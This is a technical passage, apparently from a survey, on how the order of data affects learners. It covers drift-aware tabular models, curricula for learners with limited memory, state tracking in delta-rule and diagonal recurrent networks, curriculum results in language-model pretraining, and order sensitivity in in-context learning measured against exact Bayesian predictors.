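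The benefit of discounting varies a good deal in practice. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple classifier that stores labelled examples and classifies each new example by a vote weighted by similarity. Giving older examples less weight raised its average accuracy over nine data streams from 70.5% to 71.7%. Most of that gain came from one stream, webcam images of buildings in Venice over twenty days, where accuracy rose from 54.0% to 61.8%. On the four artificial streams, which were designed to change, discounting changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

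### Putting the time into the example

A designer can also keep an order-invariant learner and attach the time to each example. Shuffling the examples then loses no information about their order, because the order can be recovered from the times. Similarly, a label on each toss would have shown whether the pin was metal or plastic-coated.

A learner can use exact linear regression with two features, 1 and the time t, independent N(0, 1) priors on the weights and unit noise. If the temperature readings are 0 degrees at time 1 and 4 degrees at time 2, it predicts 4 degrees at time 3. If the two readings are swapped, it predicts 1.33 degrees. The learner stores five numbers and reaches the same posterior whichever reading it processes first, as long as each reading keeps its time. However, the regression assumes a straight-line trend, so in the first case it predicts 133 degrees at time 100.

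Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, tried to learn the form of the trend instead of specifying it. TabPFN is a transformer that takes a whole labelled table as input and predicts the labels of new rows in a single pass. Its developers train it on millions of artificial tables, so that its predictions approximate Bayesian ones under the prior that generated those tables. In the original TabPFN, a fixed causal network generates each table. Helli and colleagues let some of the network's connections change over time, used a second random network to determine how they change, and gave the transformer the time of each row.

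They then tested it on periods later than those it had seen, in 8 artificial and 10 real data sets. Average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative. The gain was much larger on the artificial data (66.5% to 75.4%) than on the real data (71.2% to 73.6%). On the real data, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks examples, rose only from 0.820 to 0.822. The new model was also slightly less accurate than the original TabPFN on real data from periods it had seen.

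Helli and colleagues found that the gains came from the prior over changing networks and that their special encoding of time contributed little. Their baseline results are consistent with this. On the real data, giving CatBoost, a widely used tree-based method, each row's time stamp raised its score on later periods only from 0.794 to 0.796. Training it on the most recent period alone lowered the score to 0.752. Time stamps make order available to a model, but it also needs assumptions about how the past relates to the future.

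According to *StreamTab* (2026), some successors represent time in the input features and others in the artificial training data. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) adjusts the features using statistics of the period they come from, so that the same value can mean different things in different years.

The tests by Verma and colleagues give the clearest comparison so far. On their nine streams, Drift-Resilient TabPFN averaged 83.8%, compared with 80.5% for the original TabPFN, which has the same size and architecture. But two newer models with no special provision for drift, TabICL v2 and Google's TabFM, averaged 86.0% and 86.9%. All four models used only the latest 1,000 labelled examples, and the newer two adapted mainly through that window. Drift-Resilient TabPFN still scored highest on the stream with abrupt changes, by half a point.

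Using a window requires choosing its length. On another artificial stream, TabFM recovered from a sudden change after about 60 examples with a window of 50 and about 600 with a window of 1,000. But the larger window gave sharper predictions once the change was well in the past.

*Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 data sets, found that having to predict the future made no significant difference to how models of this kind ranked, after controlling for data set size. This does not show that special treatment of time is unnecessary, because the ranks would stay the same if drift hurt all the methods equally. Most of the methods these models were ranked against have no model of drift either, and the benchmark turned dates into ordinary input features for every method.

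### Someone has to choose the kind of change

All these methods for using order require the form of the time dependence to be specified or learned in advance. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024) make this explicit in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*. In their framework, the designer specifies the usual model of the measurements, a variable that describes the change (such as the time since the last change point), and a rule that turns this variable into a prior for the next example. With pre-training, the designer still has to choose what kinds of change to include in the artificial data. Helli and colleagues concede that real changes may have complexities their prior doesn't capture.

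An engineer unsure of q could run eight Kalman filters with different values of q, give them equal starting weights, and reweight them by how well they predict. The combination is an exact Bayesian learner that uses a fixed amount of memory, and its total log loss exceeds the best filter's by at most 3 bits.

But this only protects against choosing wrongly among the options on the list. Suppose the readings alternate between 0 and 4. A learner that ignores order will soon predict about 2 every time and be wrong by 2. A Kalman filter with q = r = 1 predicts 2.9 after each 4 and 1.1 after each 0, so it is wrong by 2.9 every time. Every positive value of q gives a long-run error above 2, because the random-walk model moves its prediction toward the last reading, while the next reading is always the other value. A two-state Markov chain would predict the sequence almost perfectly after a few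 readings.

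## Lessons that build on each other: where an order-invariant learner falls short

Models of drift use the order of the data because the unknown quantity changes. Order can also matter when that quantity stays fixed, because a learner may need one example before it can use another.

### Two messages about two unknowns

Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and a learner starts by giving each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter. One message says that A = 1, and another says that B = A. Together they imply that B = 1.

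A learner that stores the full posterior keeps a probability for each combination of A and B. "A = 1" rules out the two combinations with A = 0, and "B = A" rules out the two in which A and B differ. After both messages, in either order, only A = 1, B = 1 remains.

Now suppose the learner stores only two numbers, the probability that A = 1 and the probability that B = 1. On its own, "B = A" changes neither number, since A and B are as likely to be both 0 as both 1. If the learner encodes each message separately and adds up the results, as SB-MCL does with its examples, this message contributes nothing. Whichever message comes first, the learner ends up certain about A and undecided about B.

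A learner with the same two numbers can do better by using its current belief to interpret each message. It treats the stored probabilities as independent, applies Bayes' rule to the four combinations of A and B, and stores the new probability of each. If "A = 1" comes first, the learner has already stored that A is 1 when it receives "B = A", so it infers that B = 1. If "B = A" comes first, Bayes' rule links A to B, but two separate probabilities cannot record the link. Both stay at one half, and the next message, "A = 1", changes only the probability of A.

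| Learner | Final probability of B = 1, "A = 1" first | Final probability of B = 1, "B = A" first |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 1 | 1 |
| Separate probabilities, each message encoded alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Separate probabilities, each message read in light of current belief | 1 | 1/2 |

The same happens when the messages are unreliable. If each is right 90% of the time, independently of the other, the full posterior gives B = 1 a probability of 82% in both orders. The learner in the last row reaches 82% in the good order and stays at 50% in the bad one.

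Hearing "B = A" again at the end would fix the result of the bad order, because the first hearing had no effect on the learner's beliefs. But repeating messages is not safe in general. After the good order, hearing the same "A = 1" message again would raise the probability that A = 1 from 90% to 99%, although the learner has no new evidence.

### How a curriculum can make up for a small memory

Storing one more number, the probability that A and B are equal, would have preserved the link. The amount to store grows quickly with more unknowns. The full posterior over 20 yes-or-no unknowns has more than a million probabilities, while storing the unknowns separately takes 20 numbers.

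A well-ordered curriculum can make up for a learner's limited memory. Suppose one lesson is that X₁ = 1, and each later lesson is that the next unknown equals the one before it. A learner that stores 20 separate probabilities and uses its current beliefs to interpret each lesson learns all 20 unknowns if the lessons come in order. In reverse order, it learns only X₁. In a random order, it learns Xₖ only if the first k lessons arrive in the right sequence, which has probability 1/k!, so it learns about 1.7 of the 20 on average.

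An order-invariant learner with the same memory cannot benefit from the good order. Suppose its two numbers for A and B are correct after any single message. After "B = A", both are one half, as they were at the start, so "A = 1" then has the same effect as on a new learner and leaves B at one half. Since the learner ends in the same state for both orders, B must stay at one half in the good order too.

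This supports Lee and colleagues' warning about curricula, but only where the memory is too small to store the lessons. SB-MCL's encoder could reserve one of its 512 coordinates for the fact "B = A", and the prediction network could combine the two facts at the end. The system would then get the right answer in either order, so it would not need a curriculum. It would have trouble only if there were more possible links than its coordinates could represent.

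### Swapping cups

In a shell game, the ball's final position depends on the order of the swaps. Suppose three cups stand in a row with a ball under the cup in position 1. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2, and then those in positions 2 and 3, moves the ball to position 3. In the reverse order, the first swap leaves the ball in position 1 and the second moves it to position 2. Both sequences contain the same two swaps, so an order-invariant learner must give the same answer to both and be wrong about at least one.

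Two updates *commute* if applying them in either order gives the same result. Adding 2 and adding 4 commute, as do an exponential-family learner's additions to its running sums, but the two cup swaps don't. If every pair of a learner's updates commutes, the learner is order-invariant, because exchanging neighbouring updates repeatedly can produce any order.

Counting how often each swap occurred doesn't help much. After a random sequence with many swaps of both kinds, the counts show whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, but the ball is still about equally likely to be in any of the three positions.

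An exact learner needs to store only three probabilities, one for each position, and exchange two of them at every swap. If the probabilities start at 60%, 30% and 10%, they end at 30%, 10% and 60% in the original order, and at 10%, 60% and 30% in the reverse order. A learner with fixed memory can therefore handle this case, provided its updates don't commute.

Son and colleagues list curriculum learning and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions, as settings where ignoring order could be a limitation. A larger memory can remove the need for a curriculum, but a learner with commuting updates cannot follow the cups, however large its memory, unless each swap is labeled with its position in the sequence.

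### Adding to a memory and correcting it

The same distinction separates two kinds of memory in neural sequence models, which read text or other data one token at a time. A standard transformer keeps an entry for every earlier token, so its memory grows. *Linear attention* keeps a table S of fixed size instead. From each token the network computes a key k and a value v, and adds their product to the table:

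Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kvᵀ.

To look something up, it computes Sᵀq for a query vector q. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that this is equivalent to a design from the early 1990s in which one network programs the weights of another. The table is a sum of products, like Σxy in linear regression, so if each key and value depends only on its own token, the order of the tokens doesn't change the final table.

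Schlag and colleagues replaced the plain sum with a version of the *delta rule*, which corrects what the table already holds:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βk(v − Sₜ₋₁ᵀk)ᵀ.

Here k has length 1, and the network computes the rate β for each token. Suppose a program sets x = 5 and later x = 7, with the same key for both commands. Starting from an empty table, linear attention ends with 12 under that key in either order. With β = 1, the delta rule ends with whichever value came last. As *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains, the delta rule also leaves the table unchanged if the right value is already there, whereas linear attention adds the value again.

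The delta rule is the least-mean-squares step from linear regression, with a rate that can vary. Recursive least squares also corrects errors but is order-invariant, so error correction alone doesn't make order matter. Even delta-rule updates commute when their keys are perpendicular, so a program can store x and y under such keys in either order.

To see whether the delta rule can follow the cups, rewrite it as

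Sₜ = (I − βkkᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βkvᵀ,

and set v to zero, so that each update only multiplies the memory by a matrix. Let the memory be the list (1, 0, 0), with the 1 marking the ball. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, point out that with β = 2 and k = (1, −1, 0)/√2, the matrix exchanges the first two entries. With k = (0, 1, −1)/√2 it exchanges the last two.

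However, DeltaNet, the network built on this rule, originally kept β between 0 and 1. With β = 1 the matrix replaces two entries with their average, so the two orders of swaps give (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2, 0). The updates don't commute, and the result depends on the order. But each averaging blurs the ball's position, and after many swaps all three entries approach one third. Following the cups indefinitely requires updates that don't commute and also preserve information. Grazzi and colleagues therefore let β go up to 2, so that the matrix can scale the key's direction by a negative factor, 1 − β.

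Mamba, another fixed-memory model, uses diagonal matrices, which scale each stored number separately and take little compute. Diagonal matrices commute, but the order of updates can still matter because each update also adds an input term. Halving a number and then adding 1, for example, gives a different result from adding 1 and then halving. In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) prove that a single diagonal layer with finite precision can track a set of reversible moves only if the moves commute, so this sensitivity to order doesn't help with the cups.

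In principle, two diagonal layers can track three cups as they are swapped. One layer records whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, and the other rotates the arrangement in a direction that depends on that record. But after training on sequences of up to 60 moves, none of the diagonal models that Shakerinava and colleagues tested reached 90% accuracy on sequences of 100 or more, while an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network reached it on sequences of 1,000. One diagonal model did learn the task when training started close enough to the known solution.

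### Following swaps in practice

Researchers call this kind of problem *state tracking*, which means working out a system's current state from its starting state and a sequence of updates. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the hardest cases at every sequence length, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so the number of successive steps in one pass stays the same however many swaps there are. Permutations of five objects are already among the hardest cases.

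Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of 32 moves that either swapped two of five objects or left the order unchanged. A one-layer DeltaNet with the extended range learned the task fully, while a five-layer DeltaNet with the original range worked only slightly beyond the training length. Arbitrary permutations were harder, because rearranging five objects can take four swaps and a delta-rule step performs only one. *DeltaProduct* (2025) multiplies several such steps for each token.

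Some state-tracking tests don't depend on order. Reordering a string doesn't change whether it contains an odd number of 1s, yet on a scale where 0 is random guessing, DeltaNet scored 0.017 on this task with the original range and 1.000 with the extended range. The extended range helps because the task requires the memory to keep flipping between two values without fading.

In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), the swaps are Python commands that rearrange five variables, with occasional print statements that reveal part of the result. The models had 280 million weights and learned by predicting the next token, as language models do. Only DeltaNet with the extended range learned to track the variables and kept tracking them on longer sequences, in all five training runs. In one trained model, one component in layer 12 consistently set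 β close to 2. Restricting that component to the old range sharply reduced accuracy, while restricting any other component in the layer made no difference.

Siems and colleagues also consider swaps that may or may not have happened. Suppose a program exchanges a and b with probability one half, then prints a, which still has its original value. The exact learner's probabilities for the original and exchanged orders move from (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2). It then rules out the exchanged order and rescales to (1, 0). A linear update can do everything except rescale, so it ends with (1/2, 0). After 150 such rounds the remaining number is 2⁻¹⁵⁰, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Siems and colleagues show that the natural linear representation of such beliefs can shrink exponentially like this, and that nonlinear recurrent networks can do better.

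The broadest test so far is StateBench, from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). It has four levels. Variables never change in the first, a program can overwrite them in the second, it can also add to them in the third (wrapping around at a maximum), and it can also swap them in the fourth. The researchers trained models with 275 million weights on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet, a version that can also fade its whole memory, was perfect at the first three levels. On swaps, the variant with negative factors worked up to about ten times the training length, while the variant without them failed just beyond that length. Transformers didn't fully learn the swaps even at the training lengths.

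Large pretrained models also had difficulty. Two open models with 7 billion weights, one a transformer and one a hybrid that included recurrent layers, scored about 90% on overwritten variables and no better than chance on swaps. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna did well on overwritten variables, but when a program also increased or swapped variables, their accuracy fell to chance at input lengths somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. An architecture that can represent swaps is evidently not enough if the model doesn't learn to track them from ordinary training text.

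*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) notes that a fixed-size memory cannot retain everything in a long text, so attention has the advantage when a model must copy or recall an earlier passage. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention, for example by using the recurrent layers to track which item a program points to and attention to retrieve it.

### Sorting the training data

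A network that learns to follow swaps usually trains on sequences presented in random order, with the swaps inside each sequence kept in order. Curriculum researchers study whether the order of the training examples also matters. They often sort the examples by a difficulty score computed from the examples themselves, such as length. A learner that had stored all the examples could compute the same scores, so sorting would give it no new information. Any gain from sorting must therefore come from how a limited learner processes the data. Shuffling the swaps within a sequence, by contrast, destroys information that training cannot recover.

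Bengio, Louradour and colleagues started the modern literature with *Curriculum Learning* (2009). They trained a network with three hidden layers to distinguish rectangles, ellipses and triangles, first on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the full variety. Across 20 random starting points for each schedule, they got the best results by spending half of the maximum training time on the easy shapes. Because the curriculum included extra examples, they also trained a network on both sets mixed together, and its error was significantly higher than with the best curriculum.

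Their explanation concerns optimization, the search for good weights. A network's loss has many local minima, and gradient descent can settle in a poor one. Starting with easy examples gives a smoother version of the problem, whose solution may be a good starting point for the full one. In *On the Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2019) support this view by proving that, under mild conditions, an ideal curriculum changes the shape of the loss but not the location of its global minimum. Exact linear regression gains nothing from this because it calculates its answer directly.

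In a much larger study, *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained over 25,000 image classifiers. They combined 180 schedules for introducing the data with three orders: easy first, hard first and random. They compared the best results with the best of 180 groups of ordinary training runs, so that picking the best of many attempts didn't favor the curricula. No order gave a statistically significant improvement. Putting easy examples first did help when they cut training from 35,200 steps to 1,760 or 352, or when some labels were wrong. A curriculum that helps only when training is short speeds up learning without adding information.

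Recent work on language models often changes both the training examples and their order. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separates the two effects. The researchers took three curricula that had peaked early, shuffled the data used up to the peak, and trained again. The shuffled data gave better results than ordinary random training, which suggests that leaving out the hardest examples had helped. The original order did better still, so order accounted for part of the gain.

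*What Should Data Teach?* (2026) compares three orders of the same warm-up examples. The perplexities (a measure of prediction error derived from log loss) were 7.669, 7.687 and 7.702. The gap between best and worst is about 0.006 bits per token, and the ranking was reversed on web text. In a longer run of 75 billion tokens, a curriculum reached a perplexity of 12.602, against 12.656 for ordinary training, again a gain of about 0.006 bits per token.

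Much of the effect of order seems to depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), raising the share of carefully selected data in the last tenth of training gave the best benchmark score, 38.10, when the learning rate stayed constant until that last tenth and then fell. The same change slightly lowered the score when the rate declined gradually throughout training. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), models with 610 million weights did best when high-quality data came at the point in training from which the final model retained most. These results concern how well models trained by gradient descent retain what they learn.

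Other results are weaker or null. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty. Models went through the same phases of learning in every order. The curricula made training more stable in small models, but the difference narrowed in larger ones. The StateBench researchers sorted their swap sequences by how sensitive the final state was to changes along the way, with the least sensitive first. The sorting made almost no difference to recurrent and hybrid models and slightly helped one of the two kinds of transformer.

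### When an order effect is noise

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, tested whether order effects would replicate. They fine-tuned 12 language models in 761 runs, using sets of competition mathematics problems that taught different skills. The largest effect of training one skill before another was 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, but two repeats of that comparison gave 0.010 and −0.015. For two of six pairs of skills, the effect changed sign between independent runs. In contrast, doubling the amount of data reliably added about 0.046.

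They explain where order enters using a linear model trained by gradient descent. Let Σ_A and Σ_B be the averages of xxᵀ over the examples of the two skills. Training on one skill for T steps with learning rate η multiplies the error in the weights by (I − ηΣ)ᵀ, where the superscript here means T repeated multiplications. For small η, the leading difference between the two orders is proportional to

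η²T²(Σ_BΣ_A − Σ_AΣ_B),

which is zero if the matrices commute, for example because the skills use separate features. Exact Bayesian regression adds the same kinds of matrices, so the difference never arises. Chen and colleagues also show that this term grows faster with T than another term that affects the comparison with mixed training, so an order that helps early in training may hurt later. The formula does not predict the size of the effect in a real language model.

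Training on two skills mixed together had a repeatable advantage over training on them one after the other, of 0.048 on average. About three quarters of that advantage came from avoiding ordinary catastrophic forgetting of the skill trained first.

Data order had the clearest effect when parts of the data disagreed. Chen and colleagues randomly split a set of problems into halves and wrote the answers in each half in a different but equally correct format. Training on the halves in turn instead of mixing them hardly changed how many problems the models solved, but it shifted the share of answers in one format by 0.27 in one data set and 0.44 in another. When both halves used the same format, the shift was only 0.005. The effect disappeared when every training problem stated which format to use.

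## Transformers given examples in a prompt: order effects and their measured cost

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can learn from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, unlike in fine-tuning. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Given "cat: chat, dog: chien, house:", a language model will usually continue with "maison". Given fifty coin flips written as 0s and 1s, it assigns 1 a probability close to the fraction of 1s so far. Each new example changes the next prediction, as in a sequential Bayesian update. For coin flips, counting gives the exact update, so researchers can measure how far a transformer departs from it and how many bits of log loss this adds.

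### How order gets in

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, which its layers then revise. An attention layer compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens and averages their values, weighted by how well the keys match the query. The model keeps a key and a value for every token in every layer, so its memory grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. The theorem on fixed-size summaries therefore doesn't restrict the transformer. Like the Cauchy learner, it still has every reading when it makes a prediction.

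A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so attention alone would treat the examples as a set. Order enters in two ways. *Position encodings* mark each token with its place in the input, which helps a model distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". A *causal mask* lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so that the model can learn to predict every token from those before it.

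The mask can make order matter even without position encodings. Suppose each layer replaces the value at each position with the average of the values up to and including that position. For the flips 1, 1, 0, the first layer gives 1, 1 and 2/3, and the second layer averages these at the last position to get 0.89. For 0, 1, 1, the first layer gives 0, 1/2 and 2/3, and the second gives 0.39. The results differ because the first flip enters all three of the first layer's averages, while the last flip enters only one. Without the mask, every position would hold 2/3 for both orders. A trained network can learn to compensate, but the design doesn't guarantee that it does so exactly.

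### Transformers that read a set

In a *transformer neural process*, each token is an example, made up of an input and its output. The tokens have no positional encodings, and every example attends to every other. To predict the output for a new input, the network has that input attend to the examples, so shuffling the examples doesn't change the prediction. TabPFN is one of the closely related *prior-fitted networks*, which usually learn from artificial data sets.

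This symmetry makes updates slow. When a new example arrives, all the earlier ones attend to it, so the network has to recompute everything it had stored. With N examples, that takes time proportional to N² per update, and to N³ over the whole stream. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (Mortimer, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal mask, which stops old examples from attending to new ones. The old examples' keys and values therefore remain valid, and the network has to process only the new example, in time proportional to N. Memory use still grows with the stream, and the predictions now depend on the order of the examples.

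The mask also lets the network train on all context sizes in a single pass over a sequence, with a prediction after every example. Without the mask, the network could use the answers it is being trained to predict.

Mortimer and colleagues compared the networks on artificial curves, artificial and real tabular data, and temperatures from weather stations in Africa and Europe. The table shows the average log-likelihood of the true outputs (higher is better) for the order-invariant network, and the change when a masked network replaced it.

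| Task | Order-invariant network | Mask, ordinary training | Mask, dense training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curves | 0.431 | −0.013 | −0.002 |
| Artificial tables | 0.154 | −0.020 | +0.007 |
| Skillcraft (real table) | −0.954 | +0.002 | +0.008 |
| Powerplant (real table) | −0.008 | +0.002 | +0.003 |
| Elevators (real table) | −0.322 | −0.024 | −0.009 |
| Protein (real table) | −1.152 | −0.028 | +0.036 |
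| Temperature, filling gaps | −1.703 | −0.011 | +0.018 |
| Temperature, forecasting | −2.571 | +0.030 | +0.690 |

The mask alone usually lowers accuracy slightly, and dense training more than makes up for it on most tasks. The large gain in forecasting came when the networks predicted all the targets independently. When they predicted one target at a time and fed each prediction back in, the gain shrank to 0.061, and the order-invariant network took 3.6 times as long. Unlike the transformer in Lee and colleagues' tests, the networks remained accurate on streams of more than 30,000 rows, though they had trained on tables of at most 1,024.

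### A network can ignore order and still not be exchangeable

Suppose a predictor gives the first flip of a coin a 0.5 probability of heads. It raises this to 0.7 after one head and lowers it to 0.4 after one tail. Its predictions depend only on the counts, yet it gives heads then tails a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and tails then heads 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. No prior over the coin's bias produces such predictions. Likewise, the order-invariant network ignores the order of earlier examples when it makes each prediction, but the probability it gives to a whole stream, one prediction at a time, can still depend on the stream's order.

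Mortimer and colleagues measure this weakness by comparing a predictor with an exchangeable version of itself, built like Severo's by averaging over reorderings. In the coin example, this version would give each mixed sequence a probability of 0.175. The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original to this version, about 0.005 bits here. If the true process is exchangeable, the original's divergence from the truth exceeds the averaged version's by exactly this amount. A predictor with a gap of zero is exchangeable, which they call "implicitly Bayesian".

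To estimate the gap, they gave each network 20 points on a curve and had it predict 40 more, revealing the true value after each prediction. They repeated this for several orders of the same points. The masked networks had about the same gap as the original order-invariant network. Giving up exact invariance made little difference here because the original network was already not exchangeable. WISKI, a streaming approximation to a Gaussian process, had a larger gap and lower accuracy. An exact Gaussian process would have a gap of zero, but so would a predictor that ignored its data, so they also report accuracy.

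### The price of one order, in bits

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model's log loss with that of an exact Bayesian predictor. If the data follow the Bayesian predictor's model, the language model's expected extra loss is the sum, over all steps, of the divergence from the exact prediction to the language model's prediction. Predictions that change with the order of the examples therefore add little expected loss if they stay close to the exact ones.

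When order is irrelevant, this extra loss splits into two parts. Write b for the exact prediction, q_g for the model's prediction after reading the examples in order g, and q̄ for the average of q_g over the possible orders. Then

average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J.

The first term on the right is the extra loss of the order-averaged prediction. J is the gain from averaging, which is never negative because the negative logarithm is convex.

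Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 under one order and 0.5 under another. The losses are 0.152 bits and 1 bit, which average 0.576 bits. The mean of the two predictions, 0.7, has a loss of 0.515 bits. J is the average of this reduction over the possible answers, weighted by their exact probabilities. If the exact prediction is 0.7 for this answer and 0.3 for its only rival, J is 0.17 bits. The averaged prediction equals the exact one in this example, so order accounts for all of the extra loss.

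The main tests used Qwen2.5, a family of language models from 2024 that is now old. After 256 flips, the version with 7 billion weights had an expected extra loss of 0.020 bits on the next flip, and the version with 14 billion had 0.011. For data with four symbols instead of two, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022. (Before scoring, Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the predictions to prevent extreme losses.)

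These amounts are small compared with the 1 bit that any predictor loses on a fair flip, but less so compared with the loss from having to learn the bias. After 256 flips, the Krichevsky–Trofimov learner loses about 0.003 bits per flip from not knowing the bias. An extra loss that stayed at 0.020 bits per flip would add up to 20 bits over a thousand flips, while that learner's total loss is about 5 bits above the best fixed coin's.

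Most of the extra loss seems to come from order. When Chlon and colleagues averaged the predictions over orders, the divergence at 256 flips fell to 0.0022 bits for the smaller model and 0.0010 for the larger, about a tenth of the single-order figures. They computed the divergence in the opposite direction for this comparison, which should matter little when it is so small. They also prove that a small extra loss limits how much predictions can vary with order. The limit is fairly loose, since an extra loss of 0.020 bits allows the predictions under two orders to differ by about 17 percentage points in a typical case.

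After four examples of four-symbol data, the smaller model's averaged prediction was 0.12 bits from the Bayesian prediction and 0.88 bits from the frequency rule, even after the 1% adjustment. Laplace's rule, which is Bayesian with a flat prior, fitted nearly as well. This result is evidence against the simpler explanation that the model just repeats the frequencies it has seen. The test can distinguish the two explanations at four examples because the frequency rule gives unseen symbols no probability, but it can't at 256 examples, where the Bayesian prediction and the observed frequency nearly coincide.

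The network also appears to summarize the data in the sufficient statistic, even though it still has access to the full sequence. A linear function of its internal activations recovered the number of 1s and the number of flips almost perfectly. Copying the relevant part of the activations from one prompt into another moved the second prompt's prediction more than 85% of the way to the first's, while copying a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

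On practical tasks, the benefit of averaging over several orders instead of using one varied widely. On 1,200 exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples reduced the loss by only about 0.003 bits per question and left accuracy almost unchanged. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, the model got 319 wrong in every order. On questions with retrieved passages of evidence, averaging over passage orders reduced the loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.014 for a Llama model of similar size. Averaging over 16 orders requires 16 predictions, which is hard to justify for the small improvement on the exam questions.

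### Tests that reject exact Bayesian behaviour

If a Bayesian treats flips as exchangeable, updating on imaginary flips drawn from their own predictions leaves their prediction unchanged on average. This is the *martingale property*. For example, after 1, 1, 0, the flat-prior coin learner gives heads a probability of 3/5. If it draws an imaginary flip from this prediction and updates on it, that probability rises to 4/6 after heads and falls to 3/6 after tails. Weighted by the 3/5 and 2/5 chances of those outcomes, the average is still 3/5. The predictor that starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.7 or 0.4 violates the property, because its average after one imaginary flip is 0.55.

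Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the property on Llama 2, Mistral, and several models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, all also old now. They gave each model 50 coin flips, had it generate more, and compared its output with that of an exact Bayesian learner. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of one, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 flips, more models drifted outside that range. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the exact predictions in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

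Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Chlon and colleagues accept that the tests rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but object that a failed test doesn't show how much worse a model's predictions are. The two results are compatible, partly because they concern different uses of the model. The log-loss comparison scores one prediction at a time on data from outside the model, while the martingale tests feed the model its own output, so errors can accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps.

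Falck and colleagues give an example where this distinction matters. A drug company halfway through a trial of 100 patients uses a language model to generate data for the remaining 50 and decide whether to stop early. The trial's design makes the order of the patients irrelevant, but the company's decision could depend on whether the model generates patient 51 or patient 100 first, even if the model has low log loss on the next patient.

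### Order that should matter and order that should not

Sensitivity to the order of examples is a fault only when the order carries no information. Chlon and colleagues show this by restarting Qwen2.5-7B's position numbers at each example, so that they no longer indicate which example came first. On a prediction task where order was irrelevant, this reduced the variance between orders by a factor of 21 and raised the log loss by only 3%. On a task where the first example had a special role, the same change made the log loss more than five times as high.

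They also trained small transformers from scratch. The one without position encodings gave the same prediction for every order, up to rounding error, and they conclude that order sensitivity comes from the encoding and not the architecture. But that network was designed to combine its tokens in a way that ignores order. The running averages show that a causal mask can make predictions depend on order even without position encodings, and Mortimer and colleagues gave up invariance by adding such a mask.

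A model that learns from varied data could, in principle, learn when to ignore order. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested whether language models they had fine-tuned on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments had learned to do this. For each predicted choice, they shuffled the participant's earlier trials 50 times and measured how much the prediction varied.

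The fine-tuned models were tested on two experiments, and trial order should matter in only one of them. In the first, participants saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The experimenters drew each set of three independently, so the order of earlier trials should not matter, and the models' predictions hardly varied with it. In the second, participants chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, and each offer depended on the previous answer. The predictions changed with order, as they should, because shuffling produces sequences of offers that the procedure could never have generated.

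The result fits the idea that the models use order only where it is informative, but it comes from only two experiments. In the odd-one-out experiment, a model that ignored the earlier trials altogether would also show hardly any variation. In the payment experiment, the models may have reacted to how strange the shuffled sequences were and not to the information that shuffling destroyed. Stronger evidence would be odd-one-out predictions that improve with more earlier trials but don't depend on their order.

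### Order effects in newer models

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts early work on GPT-3 which found that reordering a few examples could change accuracy by tens of percentage points. Li, Wang and colleagues tested open models with up to 27 billion weights and GPT-5 nano, using ten sets of examples in ten orders on each task. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points when only the order changed and 2.3 when the examples themselves changed. The best order for one mathematics benchmark did no better than a random order when used on another.

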